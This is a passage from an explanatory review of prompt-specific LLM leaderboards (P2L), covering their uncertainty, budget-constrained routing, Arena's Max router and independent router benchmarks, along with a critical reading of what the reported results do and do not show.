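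Frick and colleagues also used P2L to look for the strengths and weaknesses of particular models. They had a language model sort a large set of prompts into broad categories and narrower topics, then calculated a P2L ranking for each. The table gives results for OpenAI models on two narrow topics. The win rates are against GPT-4o and come from a plain Bradley-Terry version of P2L. The reliability figures come from a grounded version and give, roughly, the chance that an answer won't be called bad.

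| Model | Win rate, horror stories | Win rate, arithmetic | Reliability, horror stories | Reliability, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% (baseline) | 50% (baseline) | 80.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.2% | 47.5% | 81.0% | 23.5% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 62.4% | 44.5% | 86.0% | 25.6% |
| o1-mini | 46.9% | 68.8% | 77.1% | 90.4% |
| o1 | 54.1% | 60.7% | 81.7% | 81.4% |

The two o1 models do far better at arithmetic, which makes sense because they work through a problem at length before answering. ChatGPT-4o is the strongest at horror stories. A company that uses GPT-4o for fiction could apparently switch to the cheaper GPT-4o-mini without its users minding. On mathematics as a whole, o1-mini's predicted win rate is 60.0%, so the broad category understates its advantage at arithmetic.

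The size of these differences is much less certain. Taken at face value, the reliability figures imply that o1-mini would beat GPT-4o in at least 96% of decided votes on arithmetic, whereas the plain version of P2L predicts 69%. The two versions treat ties differently, and the way prompts are combined may also contribute to the gap, but with a disagreement this large, the figures are better for finding a weakness than for measuring it. They are also all predictions, so collecting some votes on the topic would be a sensible check before changing models because of them.

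### How certain is a ranking for one prompt?

Arena's public rankings include uncertainty intervals, but P2L gives only a single number for each model. A user can't tell whether a model's first place on a prompt is based on thousands of votes on similar prompts or only a handful.

In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) calculate a range of possible ranks for each model on a given kind of prompt. They calculate an interval for the difference between each pair of models' coefficients, and treat the pair's order as settled only if the interval excludes zero. They then count how many models are settled as better than a given model and how many as worse. If there are ten models, and two are settled as better and three as worse, the model's rank could be anywhere from 3 to 7.

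They applied this to ten models from 2025, using an Arena dataset of about 140,000 votes that is newer than P2L's. Their model is much simpler than P2L. It describes each prompt with ten yes-or-no tags, such as "code" or "creativity", and each model's coefficient is a base value plus a fixed amount for each tag that applies.

For prompts tagged only as problem solving, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first, but its 95% interval ran from 1 to 8, and eight of the ten models could have been first. By contrast, Grok-4 was definitely first on prompts that carried several creative tags and definitely last on complex coding prompts. Prompt-specific rankings can therefore contain real information, but a ranking without intervals doesn't show which parts are reliable.

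Some of the wider intervals may make the problem look worse than it is. Real prompts usually have several tags, so a prompt tagged only as problem solving is unusual, and the intervals for complex coding prompts were narrower. P2L also had about ten times as many votes. But it uses them to make far finer distinctions, so its rankings for individual prompts could be just as uncertain.

Avelar Menendez and colleagues also looked at prompt length, using an older set of 55,000 votes and five models. For prompts of 14 to 88 tokens, two versions of GPT-4 were clearly first and second. Beyond 1,127 tokens, the data did not establish the order of any two models. P2L would give a complete ranking in both cases, without indicating that the second is doubtful.

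P2L's last layer has the same form as their model, with $h(z)$ in place of the tags, but their intervals do not carry over directly. Their proof assumes a short list of features fixed in advance, and P2L learns its features from the votes. One could instead retrain P2L many times on resampled votes and see how much the ranks move, but that would take a lot of compute and might still give misleading intervals. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) reports simulations in which intervals from resampling contained the true ranks only 66% of the time when some models were equally good, compared with 98% for intervals built from tests on each pair.

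Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, offer a compromise between P2L and a separate ranking for each category. They assume that a few underlying abilities, such as reasoning or style, explain most of a model's performance across tasks. With two such abilities, a table of ten tasks and thirty models takes about 80 numbers to describe instead of 300, so votes on one task help to estimate the others. Their method marks each model as definitely in the top group, definitely outside it, or unresolved, and on Arena data it left fewer cases unresolved than separate rankings did. However, it works with fixed categories, so it can't rank models on any given prompt as P2L can.

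### New models and circular preferences

P2L's output layer has one output for each model on its list, so adding a new model requires both retraining and votes on a wide range of prompts. Retraining is the smaller obstacle, since Arena trained a production-scale P2L model in four days, according to NVIDIA, which supplied the hardware. The released code can also freeze the language model and train only the output layer, which might reduce the computation needed to add a model. Collecting the votes still takes time, so P2L can't evaluate a new model in the days after its release, when people most want to know what it can do.

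The Bradley-Terry formula also requires the win rates on each prompt to be consistent with one another. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, then A has to beat C 69% of the time. But real preferences can be circular. For example, three equally large groups of voters might rank the answers to a prompt A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of voters would then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No set of coefficients can reproduce this, and the best fit predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

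P2L avoids circles that come from mixing different prompts, because it ranks models separately for each prompt. If the three groups were three kinds of prompt instead of three kinds of voter, P2L could represent all of them correctly. It can't do this when voters disagree about a single prompt, but information about the person voting would help.

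## Does choosing a model for each prompt beat always using the best one?

A router can beat the best single model only if different models are best on different prompts and the router can predict which one to use before any of them answers. Frick and colleagues built a router from P2L's predictions and tested it on Arena.

### Routing with and without a budget

Without a budget, the router sends each prompt to the model with the highest P2L coefficient. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that model has the best chance of beating any opponent, so sometimes choosing another would not improve the router's chance of winning.

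With a budget, the top model may be too expensive. Frick and colleagues then let the router choose at random, with probabilities that solve a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software handles easily:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \pi^\top W q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi^\top c \le C, \quad \pi_m \ge 0, \quad \sum_m \pi_m = 1$$

Here $\pi_m$ is the probability of sending the prompt to model $m$, $c_m$ is the average cost of an answer from that model, and $C$ is the budget. $W$ is a table of predicted win rates on this prompt, whose entry for models $b$ and $a$ is $\sigma(\theta_b(z) - \theta_a(z))$. $q$ lists how often the router will face each opponent, so $\pi^\top W q$ is the router's expected win rate. If the top model fits the budget, the router always uses it. Otherwise it typically splits its choices between a stronger model and a cheaper one, and it never needs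 more than two models.

A developer might prefer to maximize the router's position on the leaderboard, as if the router were a model itself. Frick and colleagues prove that this has the same solution. If the router wins a share $R$ of its battles, its own coefficient $\theta'$ is the value that satisfies

$$\sum_a q_a\, \sigma\big(\theta' - \theta_a(z)\big) = R$$

The left side of the equation always rises with $\theta'$, so a higher win rate means a higher coefficient, and the same probabilities maximize both. Solving the equation also predicts the router's position before deployment. The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds, and Frick and colleagues warn that the equivalence would fail if preferences were circular.

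The budget rule has a weakness that Frick and colleagues don't discuss. They describe $C$ as a limit on average cost, but their theorem and its appendix proof apply the limit to each prompt separately. Suppose a strong model costs 10, a cheap one costs 1, and the budget is 5.5. The strong model wins 80% of the time on one prompt and 55% on another, while the cheap model wins 50% on both. The linear program uses each model half the time on each prompt, for an average win rate of 58.75%. Using the strong model for the first prompt and the cheap one for the second has the same average cost but wins 65% of the time. Against a single opponent, that would raise the router's Arena score by about 46 points.

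A router can avoid this waste by choosing the model with the highest win rate minus $\lambda$ times cost, with the same $\lambda$ for every prompt. Li (2025) uses an objective of this form in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*. In the example, the strong model always costs 9 more, but it adds 30 percentage points on the first prompt and only 5 on the second. With any $\lambda$ between about 0.006 and 0.033, the router therefore uses the strong model only for the first prompt. But setting $\lambda$ to meet a budget requires some idea of which prompts will arrive, whereas the linear program requires only the current prompt.

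### The January 2025 trial

From 19 to 27 January 2025, four P2L routers competed on Arena with no budget limit. They were built on language models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, chose among 34 models, and took part in 8,616 battles in total. All four scored higher than the best single model, Google's Gemini-exp-1206, which scored 1364. The best router scored 1389, and a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the votes that pick a winner.

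The advantage was larger where single models were weak. When Frick and colleagues compared each router's or model's score in its worst category, the best router led the best single model by 51 points, equivalent to winning about 57% of decided votes. The 7-billion-parameter router sent many mathematics prompts to o1 and many creative prompts to Gemini-exp-1206, so it could avoid some of each model's weaknesses.

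The 1.5-billion-parameter router scored higher overall than the 7-billion one, and Frick and colleagues attribute this to chance. In that case, part of the 25-point lead is probably luck too. If the routers shared the battles equally, each had about 2,150, which gives a standard error of at least 7 points. The top score among four equally good routers would then be about 8 points too high on average. All four routers beat Gemini-exp-1206, which is better evidence for routing than the winner's score.

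Frick and colleagues also tested the budgeted version on Arena, with the 7-billion-parameter router choosing among seven models. They ran it with five limits, from about 0.2 to 1.2 cents per answer, and with no limit. The router scored higher than single models of similar cost, overall and in creative writing. Their cost estimate multiplies a model's price per output token by the average length of its answers on Arena. It leaves out the cost of reading the prompt and of running P2L, and for a given model it is the same whether the prompt asks for an essay or a single word.

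### Pleasing voters and being correct

A high Arena score shows that voters liked the router's choices, which is also what P2L learned to predict. To see whether the choices were correct, Frick and colleagues used LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions whose answers can be checked objectively. The table shows the leading results and a few others.

| Model or router | LiveBench score |
|---|---|
| P2L router, 7 billion parameters | 59.3 |
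| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 59.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 59.0 |
| P2L router, 1.5 billion parameters | 58.4 |
| P2L router, 3 billion parameters | 57.8 |
| Athene-v2-chat | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 52.8 |
| ChatGPT-4o, November 2024 | 49.4 |

The largest router's exact score was 59.275, a lead of about 0.1 points, or roughly one question in 1,000. That is no real evidence that routing beats always using Claude. All five smaller routers scored below both versions of Claude, so the results don't support Frick and colleagues' claim that much smaller routers, such as the 1.5-billion-parameter one, match or exceed the top single models.

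Still, someone with only Arena's votes might not have picked Claude. ChatGPT-4o was among Arena's top models at the time, yet it scored almost 10 points lower than the router. P2L had learned from votes alone to prefer other models on many questions with a correct answer. But it did not fully use the models' different strengths, since choosing the best model for each of LiveBench's six subjects in hindsight would have scored about 60.5.

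Routing looked more useful under a price limit. With caps from $2 to $15 per million tokens, the router roughly matched or beat the best affordable model. It gained most when the budget allowed occasional use of an expensive model.

### From P2L to Max

In February 2026 Arena launched a router, Max, which draws on more than 5 million votes. A version code-named theta-hat came first on the overall leaderboard with 1500 points and led every major category. A faster version, arcstride, scored 1495 and started answering more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. Arena made the faster kind the default for visitors who chat with one model at a time. This seems sensible, since a five-point lead amounts to less than one extra win per hundred decided votes.

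Max's results follow the same pattern as P2L's. Max ranked first in user votes, but on fixed benchmarks Arena reports only that it was on par with the top models. Arena says it did not explicitly optimize Max for those benchmarks. Arena also tried several versions, including six experimental ones in December 2025, so the best scores may again be partly due to luck.

At first Max handled only text and did not accept file uploads (Arena, 2026). On 5 May 2026 Arena extended it to web search, image understanding, image generation and editing, and front-end coding. Arena reports that Max outranked every model it could choose from in all the supported arenas except the two for image editing, where it came second. The comparison covers only models that were available when Arena last trained and evaluated Max, so it doesn't show how Max compares with newer ones.

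For prompts with images, Max beat the best single model by 3 points and was more than 20 seconds faster. It sent 62% of prompts to one version of GPT-5.2, and Arena attributes a 12-point gain to the other 38%. A 3-point lead means winning about 50.4% of decided votes, so the main benefit was similar quality with a much shorter wait.

On 12 October 2026 Arena released a version of Max for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Arena describes its performance as "frontier" and says it costs 37% less than top models. Neither claim implies that Max performs better than the best single agent.

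Max probably descends from P2L. Theta-hat is the spoken form of $\hat\theta$, the 2025 paper's symbol for P2L's trained model. Arena's *March 2026* (2026) also names Evan Frick, P2L's first author, as one of two researchers who explained how Max works. But Arena did not mention P2L in its launch announcement, or say whether Max still predicts Bradley-Terry coefficients. It disclosed the number of votes, the scores and some of the routing choices, but not the method. Max's success is therefore good evidence that votes can train a useful router, but weaker evidence for P2L in particular.

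### Do learned routers beat simple ones?

Frick and colleagues compared their router with single models but not with other routers. An obvious alternative is nearest-neighbour routing, which finds the past prompts most similar to a new one, averages each model's results on them, and picks the model with the best average. Li found that a well-tuned version matched and often beat more complex learned routers, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Li attributes this to the tendency of similar prompts to suit the same models, a tendency P2L also relies on.

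This method would need changes to work with Arena's data, because an Arena battle compares only two models, while Li's benchmarks have a score for every model on each prompt. A nearest-neighbour router would have to fit a small Bradley-Terry model to votes on similar prompts, and many pairs of models might have no votes on those prompts. P2L may have an advantage on this kind of data because it can share information across all its training prompts.

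On ordinary benchmarks, the gains from routing are modest. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten routers in *LLMRouterBench*, but not P2L. Choosing among 13 leading models, the best routers beat GPT-5, the best single model, by up to 4%, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several others did not beat GPT-5. The commercial router OpenRouter did 24.7% worse, although it chose from a different set of models.

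A separate test by the same researchers, with 20 small models, suggests why the gains are limited. The best routers did about as well as a rule that uses the best model for each dataset, so they may be doing little more than distinguishing mathematics questions from programming questions. On questions that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, two of the leading routers picked a model that had answered correctly less than 25% of the time.

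*The Routing Plateau* (2026), an independent study, tested 21 routers, including P2L, on five benchmarks. Many, including nearest-neighbour methods, reached similar accuracy. The best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle, a hypothetical router that knows in advance which models will answer correctly. More training data, larger text encoders and end-to-end training raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average across eight routers. P2L's predictions of votes had improved steadily with data and model size, but better predictions help a router only when they change which model it ranks first.

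The gap between routers and the oracle overstates how much routers could improve, because some of it is luck. If eight models guess at random on a question with four options, there is a 90% chance that at least one is right. The oracle would therefore score 90% on such questions, but no real router could be expected to do better than 25%. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) therefore distinguishes three quantities: the oracle's gain, the most that any router could gain by reading the prompt, and what a trained router achieves.

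The experiment covered eight small open models on four benchmarks, three of them multiple-choice. A perfect router would have gained 9.7 to 30.7 points over the best single model, while the best actual router gained 1.4 to 2.6. A stricter analysis of three routers, which corrected for picking the winner after seeing the results, did not establish that any beat the best single model. The benchmarks had only 200 to 300 questions each, so this doesn't show that the gains were zero. But a developer with a similarly small test set could easily mistake a lucky result for evidence that a router works.

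The independent evidence is more encouraging on cost. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 routers on 8,400 questions, again without P2L. Most came close to the cost and accuracy of always using their own strongest model, but two cut costs by roughly 35% while losing less than 2% in accuracy. These results and the saving of up to 31.7% in LLMRouterBench make Arena's 37% saving for agents plausible, though agents' tasks are quite different from single questions.

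Lu and colleagues also reworded questions and added typos, and found that routers often switched models in response. Switching is a fault only if the new choice is worse, and a router that always used one model would pass this test perfectly. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested routers trained on Arena votes to choose between a strong model and a weak one. Most relied heavily on the strong model for several sets of mathematics and coding questions, and choosing at random was competitive with the routers on simpler tasks.

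Most of these tests measure whether answers are correct, so they don't contradict P2L's success with voters. In *RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026), people voted on answers from models that different routers had selected. A router design that led RouterArena's ranking for accuracy and cost came last of 19. There were only 109 votes in total, so this could easily be chance, but this kind of experiment is well suited to testing whether choosing models for correctness conflicts with choosing them for voters' preferences.

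Where correctness matters most, such as in medicine, developers could adjust the votes before training a router on them. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Router*, consider the choice between a premium model and a cheap one. They write $m(q)$ for the premium model's advantage on prompt $q$ according to experts or known answers, and $\eta(q)$ for its advantage according to votes. The correction is

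$$\Delta(q) = m(q) - \eta(q)$$

Zhang and colleagues estimate $\Delta$ by comparing a small set of expert judgments with a larger set of votes. They add it to the votes, then train the router on the corrected votes and the expert judgments. Suppose voters like two models' medical answers equally, but experts find the premium model's answers more accurate. A router trained on votes alone would choose the cheaper model, while the corrected router would choose the premium one if the gain in accuracy were worth the price. In their experiments, the correction made routing more accurate. The method still requires expert judgments for the kinds of prompt the router will face, and these are expensive to collect in the specialized fields where they are most needed.
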